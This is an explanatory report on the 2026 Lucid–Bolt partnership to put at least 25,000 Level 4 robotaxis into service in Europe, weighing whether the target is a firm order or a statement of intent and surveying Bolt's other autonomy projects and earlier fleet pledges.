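# The Lucid and Bolt plan for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe

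## What Lucid and Bolt announced

On 17 September 2026 the US electric-car maker Lucid and the Estonian ride-hailing company Bolt announced a partnership to develop and run robotaxis, or driverless taxis, in Europe. Bolt aims to put at least 25,000 of them into service in major European cities. Lucid would build the cars using a design by the chip maker Nvidia for the onboard computer and sensors, and Bolt intends to own and run the fleet. On 21 October Bolt also chose Nvidia's driving software, which perceives the road, predicts what other road users will do and decides how the car should move.

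Lucid, led by chief executive Silvio Napoli, is based in Newark, California, and listed on Nasdaq. It sells two expensive electric cars, the Air saloon and the Gravity SUV, and is preparing a smaller, cheaper range. Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe* that the work with Bolt runs through a new unit, Lucid Technologies, which combines Lucid's work on AI, driver assistance and autonomy.

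Markus Villig founded Bolt in Tallinn and is still its chief executive. Customers use its app to order rides and deliveries. According to Lambert, Bolt is Europe's largest shared-mobility platform, with over 200 million customers and about 4.5 million drivers and couriers in more than 850 cities. Ride-hailing drivers normally provide their own cars, so a company of this size can own very few vehicles, but the Lucid plan would work differently.

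### The terms

Lucid and Bolt plan at least 25,000 robotaxis but have set no deadline. Bolt presents the cars as a step towards its larger goal of having 100,000 autonomous vehicles on its platform by 2035. Vehicles "on its platform" could include cars that other companies own, and Bolt has other partnerships, including with the carmaker Stellantis and the Chinese driving-software company Pony.ai. The 25,000 Lucid cars would make up a quarter of the 2035 total if all of them arrived in time.

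The companies said only that the cars would go to major European cities. Neither *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, nor *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe* (Browning, 2026) names a city. Madrid became part of the plan in October, but only as a place to collect driving data.

The cars would use Lucid's Midsize platform, the shared underbody, battery and electronics for its cheaper range. No car on that platform is on sale yet, and six weeks before the announcement Lucid had postponed the first one. The companies did not say which model the robotaxis would be. In March 2026 Lucid had shown a two-seat robotaxi concept on the same platform, the Lunar, according to a company statement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, but neither Reuters nor Browning connects it with Bolt. The choice of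 model matters because a two-seater would make a quite different taxi from a five-seat family car.

Hyperion is Nvidia's reference design for the onboard computer, cameras and other sensors of an automated vehicle, so a carmaker that adopts it need not design its own. In March, before the Lucid deal, NVIDIA (2026) listed Bolt among the companies developing robotaxis on Hyperion. The summary line under the press release's headline describes the cars as "powered by NVIDIA Hyperion", but Reuters, Browning and Lambert all wrote only that the companies expect to use it.

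Lucid and Bolt plan to start by jointly developing what they call an "ADS-ready" vehicle, before Lucid has settled the design. ADS stands for automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the car. An ADS-ready vehicle can accept such a system because it has mounts for the sensors, the wiring and power supply that the computer needs, and backup controls. If the main brakes or the power steering fail in an ordinary car, the driver can still press hard on the pedal or force the wheel round. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel, so it needs a second brake and steering circuit that the computer can use by itself.

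Reuters reported that Bolt "intends to own and operate the fleet". Bolt would therefore bear the cost of buying the cars and any losses if they stand idle. A ride-hailing company could instead leave the cars to a leasing firm or fleet contractor and only send them passengers.

The table sets out the division of work, with the October choice of software included.

| Task | Who does it | How firm the wording is |
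|---|---|---|
| Supply the cars | Lucid, on the Midsize platform | Stated as settled |
| Make the platform ADS-ready | Lucid and Bolt together | Stated as settled |
| Set requirements for vehicle, software, safety and rider experience | Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions, a dedicated Bolt unit | Bolt "will define" them in Browning's account, "will help set" them in Reuters's |
| Design the onboard computer and sensors | Nvidia (Hyperion) | Expected |
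| Provide the driving software | Nvidia (Alpamayo Stack), adapted to Europe with Bolt | Open in September, chosen in October |
| Build fleet infrastructure, operating systems and city partnerships | Bolt | Stated as settled |
| Own and run the fleet | Bolt | Intended |

Both companies also said that they would work with European regulators and policymakers.

### What Level 4 means

The companies are designing the vehicle for Level 4 on the driving automation scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without human intervention, but only on the roads and in the areas, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain.

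Suppose an operator in Madrid sets such a domain to cover only streets inside the M-30 ring road with speed limits of 50 km/h or less, and to exclude heavy snow. In suitable weather, a robotaxi could take a passenger from Atocha station to Chamartín station, because the whole route is on city streets inside the ring. The airport is outside the ring and the usual route there is by motorway, so the app would decline an airport trip or send a car with a human driver.

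If heavy snow begins while the first passenger is halfway up the Paseo de la Castellana, the car is outside its domain even though it is still inside its zone. A Level 4 system has to recognise this and respond without relying on the passenger to drive, for instance by pulling into a side street and stopping. The operator then keeps the rest of the fleet parked until the streets are clear. An operator can widen the domain later, for example by adding the motorway to the airport, once it has evidence that the system copes with higher speeds. A city therefore learns very little from the label "Level 4" alone, because it can apply both to a car that can drive only around a business park in dry weather and to one that can cover all of Madrid day and night.

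Driver assistance relies on a person to back up the car. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and change lanes by itself, even for a whole trip, but a person has to watch the road throughout and be ready to step in immediately. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when the system signals. Neither level works with an empty driver's seat. Two cars might handle the same junction equally smoothly and still be at different levels, because one of them needs a human backup.

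Electrek (2025) reported that Lucid would begin with "eyes-on" driving from start to destination in the Gravity, under the label L2++. This is an industry label, not an SAE level, and usually means very capable Level 2 driving with the driver still in charge. For its midsize cars, Lucid aimed for Level 4, which it described as "eyes-off, hands-off, and mind-off". Those plans were for cars sold to private buyers. A taxi fleet is in one way an easier place to start, because the operator decides where each car goes and can keep it within the areas and conditions its system is designed for.

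A driving automation level applies to a complete automated driving system (ADS). It describes what the system is designed to do, not how safely it does it. El Español's *Bolt entra en la guerra del taxi autónomo en Madrid* (2026) aptly described the Lucids as "prepared" for Level 4, because an ADS-ready car with Hyperion on board cannot drive itself at any level without driving software.

### A target, a framework or an order

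Accounts of the deal differ on how firmly Bolt has committed to the 25,000 cars. Lucid (2026) wrote cautiously in the standfirst of the press release that Bolt "aims to deploy" them. Reuters wrote that Bolt "plans to deploy" them. Holt (2026) used the same verb in the Engadget article *Lucid and Bolt plan to deploy at least 25,000 robotaxis across Europe* and added underneath, "At least that's the hope." Browning wrote more firmly that Bolt "has agreed to deploy" the cars, and called the deal Bolt's largest commitment yet in its autonomy strategy.

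The difference matters because three quite distinct arrangements can stand behind a number like this.

A firm order is a contract to buy a fixed quantity at a fixed price on set delivery dates. The buyer usually puts down a deposit and has to pay something if it backs out. If Bolt had placed a firm order for 25,000 cars, at 5,000 a year for five years, and took only 1,000 in the first year, Lucid could claim under the contract for the other 4,000. Lucid could also show the order to lenders and parts suppliers as evidence of future income.

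A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, such as the specification, how the price is determined, and who pays for which engineering work. The buyer then orders in batches. Bolt might, for example, order 300 cars for a first city and never order more, and it would owe nothing further unless the agreement required a minimum order.

A deployment target is weaker than either, because the company says how many vehicles it aims to put into service but isn't bound to buy them. If Bolt missed its target by 20,000 cars, or dropped it, the consequence would be embarrassment.

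The published wording suggests that the 25,000 cars are a target, not an order. The companies themselves used "aims" and "intends", and they would have had every reason to write "ordered" if Bolt had ordered. Browning uses a stronger verb, but the rest of the article gives no price, quantity schedule or purchase contract, and its headline uses the word "target". *Lucid, Bolt partner on 25,000 autonomous vehicles for Europe* (Vimal, 2026) is probably the most exact, reporting that the two companies had "agreed a partnership" and were "targeting" the cars. On that reading, the agreement covers the joint work, and the number of cars is an aim outside it. The contract may well bind each side to do some engineering, but nothing in these accounts shows that it binds Bolt to buy any cars.

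A deal can have substance even if its wording is cautious. When Uber, Lucid and the driving-software company Nuro announced a robotaxi programme in July 2025, Uber also only "aims to deploy" 20,000 or more cars, according to the text published by the law firm O'Melveny. But that text also gave a period of six years, a launch in a US city the following year, and Uber's plan to invest several hundred million dollars in its two partners. Outsiders could check each of these details over time, while the Bolt announcement gave them much less to check.

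### What was missing, and what changed in October

The plan announced in September lacked an order, a payment, a date and a supplier of driving software, all of which a vehicle programme of this size would normally have. Neither Reuters nor Browning reports that Bolt had ordered any cars, paid a deposit or invested in Lucid, and neither gives a date for the first car or the first ride. An order could exist without appearing in these two reports, but a binding sale of 25,000 cars would have been the biggest fact in the story for a listed carmaker, and it would be odd for Lucid to keep quiet about it. Lucid's shares still rose 5.5% in trading before the market opened.

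*Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) notes that nobody said in September who would write the driving software. Bolt said only that it would bring in partners later, and on 21 October it brought in Nvidia. The fleet is to use Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack, which runs on Hyperion, and the two companies will adapt the software to European driving. Bolt plans to put the same software into other manufacturers' vehicles after Lucid's.

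That announcement was also the first to include a place and a year. Bolt wants to start collecting driving data in Madrid in 2027 to develop and validate the software, but it needs regulatory approval to do so. The cars will carry no passengers at the start. Lambert described this plan in detail, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), reporting on Nvidia's Berlin conference, also described road-data collection that depends on approval. Their account is safer to rely on than the claim in El Español's headline that a Madrid service would open in 2027. Lambert named Germany and France as the next important markets, while 凤凰网 mentioned only Germany.

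Lucid test cars are due in Madrid in 2027, but Bolt did not say which model they would be, and the start date for paid rides remained open. The purchase was also unsettled, since 凤凰网 reported only that Bolt "plans" to deploy the 25,000 Lucids.

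## The companies' case for the plan

Bolt has not ordered the cars, but it has reasons for wanting them. Neither company has set these out in one place. Their announcements, and Markus Villig's remarks since November 2025, add up to an argument with four premises:

1. European roads and rules differ enough from American and Chinese ones to call for a vehicle and software prepared for Europe.
2. Bolt already has much of what a robotaxi service needs besides the car: riders, records of their trips and working relations with cities.
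3. A car that Lucid and Bolt design together for taxi work will cost less per kilometre than a private car converted afterwards.
4. A company that owns its robotaxis decides where they run and what a ride costs, and no other operator can withdraw them.

If all four premises hold, it makes sense for Bolt to start work on a car years before it can use one, and to plan for tens of thousands, since few carmakers would adapt a platform for a few hundred taxis. The premise about cost has the least public evidence behind it. Neither Lambert nor Browning reports an estimate of what joint design would save.

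Villig also worries more broadly about European industry. In remarks that EVwire published when Bolt teamed up with Pony.ai, he said that about a tenth of the EU's economy is involved in making cars and that it would be "a disaster" if Europe ended up without self-driving technology of its own. He added that he would like Bolt's technology partner to be European. Bolt has so far chosen Chinese and American driving software, so the plan would give Europe a large robotaxi operator but not its own self-driving technology.

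### Bolt's programme

Lucid was Bolt's fourth robotaxi partner in ten months. The first was Pony.ai, in November 2025. It had already deployed 720 robotaxis and was carrying paying passengers in four Chinese cities. In Reuters' *Bolt Partners with Pony.ai to Build Europe's First Robotaxi Service* (2025), Villig said he wanted Bolt to be among the first platforms with fully driverless cars in the EU. Bolt hoped to begin testing in 2026 and to run the cars without drivers by 2027.

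In December 2025 Bolt also agreed with Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Opel, to "jointly explore" Level 4 vehicles for commercial use, according to Highways News' *Stellantis and Bolt partner to advance large-scale deployment of driverless mobility*. They chose two Stellantis platforms, the eK0 medium-size van and the STLA Small, with trials from 2026 and a first production target in 2029. Stellantis already had a memorandum of understanding with Pony.ai on electric vans from October 2025, according to heise's *Robotaxis for Europe*.

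By February 2026 Bolt was describing its aim as a "full-stack solution" for Europe, in a statement with PAVE Europe (2026), a coalition that educates the public about automated vehicles. Bolt seems to mean a complete service, from the car and its software to the app and the depot, in which it combines parts made by other companies. Its Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions unit handles technical integration, regulatory approvals and city partnerships. Jevgeni Kabanov, Bolt's president and head of autonomous driving, said in the same statement that the technology was ready, and that Europe still needed public trust, clear regulation and operators who understand its cities. His claim about the technology was fair for Pony.ai's system in China but much less so for the Lucid cars, which still had no driving software seven months later.

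Nvidia partnered with Bolt in March 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference. In *NVIDIA and Bolt Join Forces to Power Robotaxis in Europe*, Landes described the deal as combining Nvidia's driving technology with Bolt's European fleet data. In June, Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis announced a joint pilot in Luxembourg, and Lucid followed in September.

Bolt presents all of these as steps towards 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2035. According to Browning (2026) in *Bolt starts self-driving operations in Luxembourg*, the goal covers Europe and the wider UNECE region, named after a United Nations commission whose members include Turkey, the Central Asian states and the United States. If series production begins in 2029, as Stellantis plans, Bolt will have seven years to reach its goal and will need to add about 14,300 vehicles a year, not counting replacements.

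### The Luxembourg pilot

On 26 November 2026 Bolt announced that five cars had begun driving themselves on public roads in Bissen and Niederanven, two Luxembourg communes. The mobility ministry's permit for scientific testing took effect on 1 November, according to Tageblatt's *Fahrerlose Autos in Niederanven und Bissen* (2026). A trained operator sits in each car and can step in. The public cannot book rides.

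According to *Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis to launch autonomous mobility testing program in Luxembourg* (2026), the partners wanted to learn whether Pony.ai's seventh-generation system is safe and performs well in local traffic. They also wanted to learn how to run the business around it, including how to connect the cars to Bolt's app, manage the fleet and work with regulators. They aim to be ready for driverless operation by the end of the pilot. Kayser (2026) reported in *Bolt a Pony.ai testen aktuell zu Lëtzebuerg fënnef autonom Autoen* that the test should last a year and gradually expand into the denser traffic of Luxembourg City.

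Accounts conflict on when the pilot began and with which vehicles. Browning (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *Bolt plans driverless vehicle pilot in Helsinki region for 2027*, that the trial had started in June with a small fleet of Stellantis vans. But in June the partners said only that they were preparing it, and the permit dates from November, so they probably only announced the pilot in June. The vans also seem not to have arrived. AtmoGreen Studio's *Robotaxis au Luxembourg*, a minor source, identifies the five cars as Arcfox Alpha T5s, electric SUVs from the Chinese carmaker BAIC.

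The pilot is less than two weeks old, so it has achieved little so far. Bolt has a permit and five cars on the road, and it met its target of testing in 2026 with about five weeks to spare. Neither Kayser nor Browning says how far the cars have driven or how often the operators had to intervene, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the cars drive.

The next target, driverless operation in Luxembourg, has a tighter schedule. Charlotte Eisner, who runs commercialisation for Bolt's autonomous vehicles, has said it could start in 2027, subject to approval. A year-long test began in late November 2026, so if Bolt waits for it to finish, it will have about a month left to start driverless operation in 2027. Paid rides depend on a later phase that Bolt has yet to agree with the authorities.

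The Luxembourg pilot is useful to the Lucid plan mainly as practice in running a fleet. Bolt will learn how to deal with a ministry, train operators, charge and clean the cars, and send them out through its app. It will learn much less about whether a Lucid can drive safely in Europe, because the pilot cars have a different body, different sensors and Pony.ai's software instead of Nvidia's.

### European roads and rules

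In a September statement that Browning quoted, Villig argued that every part of a robotaxi service has to fit into "one system built for European roads and regulation". Kayser lists local difficulties that support part of this argument: roads are generally narrower than in the United States or China, many kinds of vehicle share them, and roundabouts complicate the driving. Helsinki would add snow and ice, which can cover lane markings and sensors and reduce grip.

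Most of these are problems for the driving software. At a roundabout, the car has to guess which vehicles will leave and then pick a gap, and changing the car's body helps very little with that, though a smaller car does help in narrow streets. Regulation also affects the hardware, because the approval authority has to accept the car's backup controls, which engineers can provide far more easily before the design is final.

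Still, Europe does not seem to need a car designed for it. Zagreb has offered fully autonomous rides to the public since August 2026, in a programme that Browning says involves Pony.ai and the Croatian developer Verne. Pony.ai developed its system in China. Bolt began in Luxembourg with a Chinese production SUV. Lucid's Midsize platform is not especially European either, since Lucid is also developing it for private buyers and Uber's robotaxis. The premise holds in a weaker form, because an operator has to adapt the software and prove it in European traffic, and early influence over the car makes that easier.

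### Riders, trip data and cities

Bolt's customers are its clearest advantage. If each robotaxi completed 25 rides a day, a fleet of 25,000 would need 625,000 rides a day, or about one ride every ten and a half months from each of Bolt's 200 million customers. Many of those customers live outside Europe or only rent scooters, so the rest would have to ride more often, but that does not look absurd for a company that operates in 23 of the 27 EU countries.

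Bolt's human drivers make this advantage larger. A new robotaxi company has to refuse trips that leave its operational design domain, and it needs enough cars for Friday night even if half of them are idle on Tuesday morning. Bolt can use human drivers for trips outside the domain and for peak demand, so its robotaxis can stay busy with the steady demand.

Bolt's trip data are a more mixed asset. Developers train driving software on recordings from cameras and often radar or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. These recordings show what was around the car and what happened next. A ride-hailing app records where a trip started and ended and roughly where the phone was in between. Between tall buildings, the phone's recorded position can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane. Bolt might notice from such records that drivers often brake hard at a certain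 junction. But the records would not show a cyclist coming out from behind a parked van, so the software could not learn from them how to respond.

The same records are useful for planning. If a city had 50,000 Bolt rides a day and 15,000 of them started and ended in the centre, 600 robotaxis doing 25 rides each could serve all of those. Bolt would then know before buying any cars that 1,000 would be too many for that zone. It could also find good places for depots and safe places to pick people up. A competitor without a ride-hailing business would have to estimate all this or learn it by experience.

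Bolt could collect driving data suitable for training the software by putting cameras in its drivers' cars, though it would need the drivers' agreement and have to comply with European privacy law. It plans instead to collect the data with Lucid test cars in Madrid from 2027. Bolt probably wouldn't need to do this if its app's records were enough to train the software.

Bolt can also point to its work with several large cities. In October 2026 it announced a project with Stellantis and the Métropole du Grand Paris, the authority for Paris and 129 surrounding municipalities. Under the plan in WebWire's *Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis*, services would start in up to five municipalities in 2028 and reach about 30 by 2030, when the partners hope to move towards commercial operation. They have submitted the project to ADACities, a European Commission initiative for automated driving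 in cities. A month after announcing the Paris project, Bolt announced a 2027 pilot with Helsinki, Espoo, Vantaa and the regional transport authority. Both projects use robotaxis to connect people to railway stations and other public transport, which city governments are likely to prefer to robotaxis that compete with buses.

However, a robotaxi service needs a permit even if the city supports it. The Paris partners still need approvals, and the Helsinki partners have not yet confirmed where the first cars will run. Governments also work with rivals. Two days before the Lucid announcement, Browning reported that Spain had given its first national Level 4 permit to Uber and the Chinese company WeRide.

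### A car designed for taxi work

A workshop that converts a finished car has to remove panels, mount sensors, lay cables and find room and power for a computer. Installing the equipment on the production line is quicker and leaves fewer connections that can fail. Bolt could also ask for things that private buyers care less about, such as seats that are easy to clean and parts that mechanics can replace quickly. A taxi earns nothing while it is being repaired, so fewer repairs spread its cost over more kilometres.

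The saving depends heavily on Bolt actually buying a large fleet. As an invented example, suppose the extra engineering costs €250 million and each car drives 400,000 km in its life. Over 25,000 cars, the engineering adds €10,000 per car, or 2.5 cents per kilometre. Over 2,500 cars, it adds €100,000 per car, or 25 cents per kilometre, and converting ordinary cars might well be cheaper. Lucid could spread some of the cost over the Midsize cars in its Uber programme if both customers accept similar hardware.

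### Owning the fleet and using several suppliers

A ride-hailing company has a strong bargaining position today because it has many drivers. Suppose a passenger pays €20, of which the driver keeps €16 and Bolt €4. No single driver can demand €18, because another will take the trip. If one company owned all the robotaxis in a city, it could demand €18, move its cars to Uber's app or sell rides through its own app. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already takes bookings through its own app in American cities and plans to launch in London. This threatens Bolt's main business, ride-hailing, which brought in 82% of its 2024 revenue according to Sacra's *Bolt-Stellantis Level 4 Partnership*.

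Lucid, Nuro and Bolt's rival Uber created their robotaxi programme "exclusively for the Uber ride-hailing platform" (O'Melveny, 2025), which keeps those cars off Bolt's app. If Bolt owned its cars, it could not lose them to a competitor's app, and it would set the fares and choose the cities. An exclusive contract like Uber's can offer some of the same protection without the cost of buying the fleet.

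Bolt also protects itself by working with several suppliers. The table shows its main projects as of early December 2026.

| Place | Car | Driving software | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Arcfox Alpha T5; Stellantis van planned | Pony.ai | Testing with safety operators |
| Madrid | Lucid | Nvidia | Data collection planned for 2027 |
| Helsinki region | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Pilot planned for 2027 |
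| Greater Paris | Stellantis | Pony.ai is a potential supplier | First services planned for 2028 |

If Lucid delivered late or raised its prices, Bolt could put more Stellantis vans into service, which gives Bolt leverage when it negotiates with Lucid. But Bolt could not switch quickly, because each combination of car and driving software needs its own testing and approval. Every extra supplier therefore adds cost and delay.

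Bolt has less protection against trouble with Nvidia. The Lucid cars would depend on Nvidia for both the computer and the driving software, and Bolt plans to use the same software in other makers' cars. In Greater Paris, Pony.ai's software would also run on Nvidia's Hyperion. A second carmaker would not help Bolt much if the problem were in the computer that both cars share.

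## The case that the plan is only a statement of intent

A sceptic can accept most of the companies' case, including Bolt's reasons for wanting 25,000 Lucids, and still doubt that Bolt will buy them. Bolt and Lucid give up very little by announcing a target that obliges neither of them to do anything, and both benefit from the news immediately. The fleet depends on several things that do not exist yet, and any one of them can fail. Companies have announced robotaxi fleets of this size before, and most of the cars never arrived. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that 25,000 cars will follow.

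Journalists have made parts of this argument. Holloway (2026), in *Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain*, wrote that the deal "carries no firm order yet". The Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), in *Lucid押注自动驾驶“翻身* (2026), pointed out that the companies had signed only a memorandum of understanding and had not said when Bolt would start ordering. Lambert stressed in September that the deal depends on a platform Lucid had just delayed. In October, after Bolt had chosen its driving software, Lambert was still asking "Which Lucid, and when?" These doubts are about terms and timing, and concluding that the plan is only a statement of intent takes a further step.

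### A target that binds nobody

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do together. It normally doesn't oblige either party to buy or sell anything, though some clauses, such as those on confidentiality, can be binding. If 财联社 is right, the deal is even weaker than a framework agreement.

The target has no deadline either, so Bolt cannot miss it. Bolt could have 2,000 cars in 2032 and truthfully say that it was still working towards 25,000. According to 财联社, Lucid's chief executive, Silvio Napoli, said the company planned to bring out its first self-driving cars on the mass-market platform in 2028 at the earliest, which does not commit Lucid to a latest date.

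It would make sense for Bolt to agree to the plan in good faith even if it thought the full fleet unlikely, because the plan gives it a nearly free option. If the Lucid turns out to be good and cheap, Bolt can order thousands, and if not, it can buy from Stellantis or someone else.

Keeping the option open takes engineers' time for joint development, and abandoning a string of targets would damage the trust Bolt will need from cities and lenders for years. But these drawbacks are small compared with the expense of buying a fleet. In October, Bolt chose Nvidia's software and planned to collect data in Madrid. A company would have to begin this way whether it was certain to buy 25,000 cars or only wanted to keep the possibility open.

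### What both companies gained at once

Lucid's shares rose 5.5% before the market opened, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Few shares trade that early, and a higher price brings Lucid no cash until it sells new shares. But it does make raising money easier, and Lucid had reason to care about that. In July, news reports had said that the consulting firm AlixPartners was helping Lucid consider bankruptcy or going private. Lucid denied this, and Napoli said the consultants were working on a turnaround plan.

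Napoli said the Bolt deal gave Lucid's board and investors more confidence and called it a very important step financially, 财联社 reported. He also expected it to help fill Lucid's new factory in Saudi Arabia.

The rise in Lucid's shares does not show that investors believed the whole plan. Lucid intends its cheaper model to cost about $50,000. At that price, 25,000 cars would bring in $1.25 billion, before any extra charge for robotaxi equipment. An investor who saw only a 10% chance of the full order would still expect $125 million in sales on average, and might pay slightly more for the shares.

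Bolt's gain is harder to measure. Bolt competes with Uber and Waymo, which are both larger, and the prospect of 25,000 cars makes it look like a serious rival when cities choose partners. Stellantis can also see from the plan that Bolt can buy elsewhere. Such gains explain why two companies might announce a fleet before they were sure of it, but they do not prove that the plan is only a statement of intent, since companies publicise firm orders for the same reasons.

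### Several parts, each of which can fail

For the fleet to reach 25,000, Lucid has to finish its platform and stay in business. Nvidia and Bolt need software that can drive in European cities without a driver. Bolt must find the money for the cars, and authorities must allow well more of them on the road than the EU's small-series limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type.

A plan can be unlikely to succeed even if each condition it depends on is likely to be met. If each of these five conditions independently has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 70% each, it falls to about 17%.

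Pony.ai once sold driver-assistance systems for carmakers to install at the factory, but stopped in the third quarter of 2024. One reason, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), was that a partner's car never reached mass production. Bolt also depends on a carmaker to mass-produce the cars it needs.

Multiplying the percentages probably understates the odds, because the conditions are connected. Selling many cars to Uber would make Lucid more likely both to finish the platform and to survive. If those two conditions were always met or missed together, there would be only four separate conditions, and the chance of meeting them all at 80% each would be 41%. Bolt could also replace a supplier that failed, though this would cause some delay. And a fleet of 3,000 would need much less money than one of 25,000, so the plan could fall far short of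 25,000 and still produce a real service. The percentages are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the true ones.

### The pledges of 2017 and 2018

Three earlier announcements were of similar size or larger. One came from Uber and two from Waymo.

| Companies and date | Number of cars | Timetable | What entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Volvo, November 2017 | Up to 24,000 XC90 SUVs | 2019 to 2021 | None as driverless taxis |
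| Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric I-Pace cars | In service from 2020, with all 20,000 built in the first two years of production | About 1,500 by May 2025, with some 2,000 more planned |
| Waymo and Fiat Chrysler, May 2018 | Up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans | Deliveries from late 2018 | Several hundred, which Waymo retired in 2023 |

Uber's agreement with Volvo is the closest precedent for Bolt's. Uber had always relied on its drivers' cars, but it planned to buy its own from Volvo. Volvo would supply a vehicle with backup steering and brakes, and Uber would add the automated driving system. In March 2018 one of Uber's Volvo test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its road tests and resumed them months later on a smaller scale. In 2019 it showed the production car Volvo had built, but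 it still had no software that could drive the car safely by itself. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a developer of driving software.

Waymo had better software and a very rich parent company, but it needed only a small share of the cars. Fiat Chrysler had delivered 600 minivans before it announced the 62,000, and Waymo's minivan fleet does not seem to have grown much beyond those 600. In June 2024, more than six years after the Jaguar announcement, Waymo recalled 672 cars to correct the software in its driverless fleet. The carmakers could have built vehicles much faster than Waymo could extend its service to new streets and cities.

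Together the three announcements allowed for 106,000 cars. Even if Waymo equipped every Jaguar it still planned to in 2025, only about 4,000 of those cars (4%) would have entered service, most of them years late. This is a small sample, and two of the three announcements came from one company. All three gave "up to" figures, which set a maximum but no minimum. Bolt's "at least 25,000" is stronger wording, but Bolt and Lucid have not announced a framework agreement or a delivery period, and Uber and Volvo had both.

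### The largest fleets today

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly results (Pony AI, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Its Chinese competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, 虎嗅网 reported, though that total may include driverless buses and street sweepers. Apollo Go, Baidu's large Chinese service, covered 30 cities by October.

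Bolt's target for Lucids alone is nearly three times the combined fleets of Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver, according to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). To reach its target, Bolt would need about 20 fleets the size of San Francisco's. At Waymo's average of roughly 300 cars in each of its 13 metropolitan areas, it would need about 80 cities.

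### Why the old record may be a poor guide

Defenders of the plan can reply that the pledges of 2017 and 2018 failed for a reason that no longer holds. Nobody then ran a commercial taxi service without a human in the car, but Waymo now does so on a large scale. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The driving itself works, although the service may still be expensive to run, since nearly half the miles its cars drove were without a passenger.

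Fleets also grow faster than they used to. Pony.ai had 720 robotaxis in November 2025 and now has almost four times as many. The company reported that insurers, who lose money if they misjudge the risk, now charge about 40% as much to cover one of its newest robotaxis as they do for a taxi with a human driver. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo hopes to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo has borrowed $5 billion, partly to pay for them. Uber has also raised its target for Lucid robotaxis.

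Waymo's new goal matches the number of Jaguars it announced in 2018, and comes about five years after it first hoped to have them. A company can therefore miss a target badly and still be running a real programme. Unlike Alphabet, however, Lucid may not have the money to wait that long.

The reply is strong evidence that robotaxis can work, but weaker support for the Lucid plan. The successful fleets belong to companies with years of experience running driverless cars, while the combination of Lucid's car and Nvidia's software has not yet carried a passenger for Bolt. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and took six years to reach 4,000 cars. If Bolt started in 2028 and grew at the same pace, it would have 4,000 Lucids in 2034. It would have to grow at a rate much closer to Pony.ai's to approach 25,000 by then.

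Europe is also at an earlier stage with robotaxis than the United States and China. Even the driverless rides in Zagreb may be less advanced than Browning reported. Pony AI dates them to September, not August, and describes them as a trial for invited passengers. The company has no reason to play down its own launch, so its account is probably correct.

### Where the two views part

Both sides can agree that Bolt wants a large fleet and that it has not committed itself to buying one. They disagree about what will happen next, and this depends on five questions:

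- Can Lucid finish the Midsize platform and build a robotaxi on it in large numbers?
- Can Nvidia's software drive that car in European cities without a human on board?
- Will Lucid stay in business long enough to deliver the cars and support them?
- Can Bolt pay for the fleet and earn enough from it?
- Will the EU and national authorities permit thousands of these cars to carry passengers?

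## Whether Lucid can build the cars, and when

Lucid has working prototypes of its first Midsize car, but it has not started selling the car or finished the factory that will build it. Bolt also needs a version that can still steer and brake after a fault with nobody at the wheel, which private buyers do not need. Lucid can probably build this version too, because it has been preparing its larger Gravity for similar work with Uber, but the dates are much less certain.

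### The Midsize platform

At an investor day in New York in March, Lucid (2026) named two SUVs on the platform, the Cosmos and the Earth, and promised a third model later. Lucid plans to start prices below $50,000. The Cosmos will come first and compete with the Tesla Model Y. The trade publication WardsAuto reported that the two SUVs will share at least 95% of their parts. Lucid could therefore reuse most of the engineering for a robotaxi based on either one.

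Lucid designed the platform around a small battery because batteries make up about 30–40% of an electric car's cost. Potter reports in *Lucid's Sub-$50,000 Electric SUV Is Coming Into Focus In New Teaser* that Lucid projects a range of roughly 300 miles (480 km) from a 69 kWh pack. Lucid also expects the car to gain 200 miles of range in 14 minutes of charging. No independent test has confirmed either projection.

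A robotaxi would not go as far on a charge as the same car without self-driving equipment, because its computer and sensors use power even when it is stationary. If they drew 1 kW through a 16-hour day, they would use 16 kWh, almost a quarter of the battery. At Lucid's best projected efficiency, 4.5 miles per kWh, that is about 70 miles of driving. With fast charging, the car could make up the loss in a short break.

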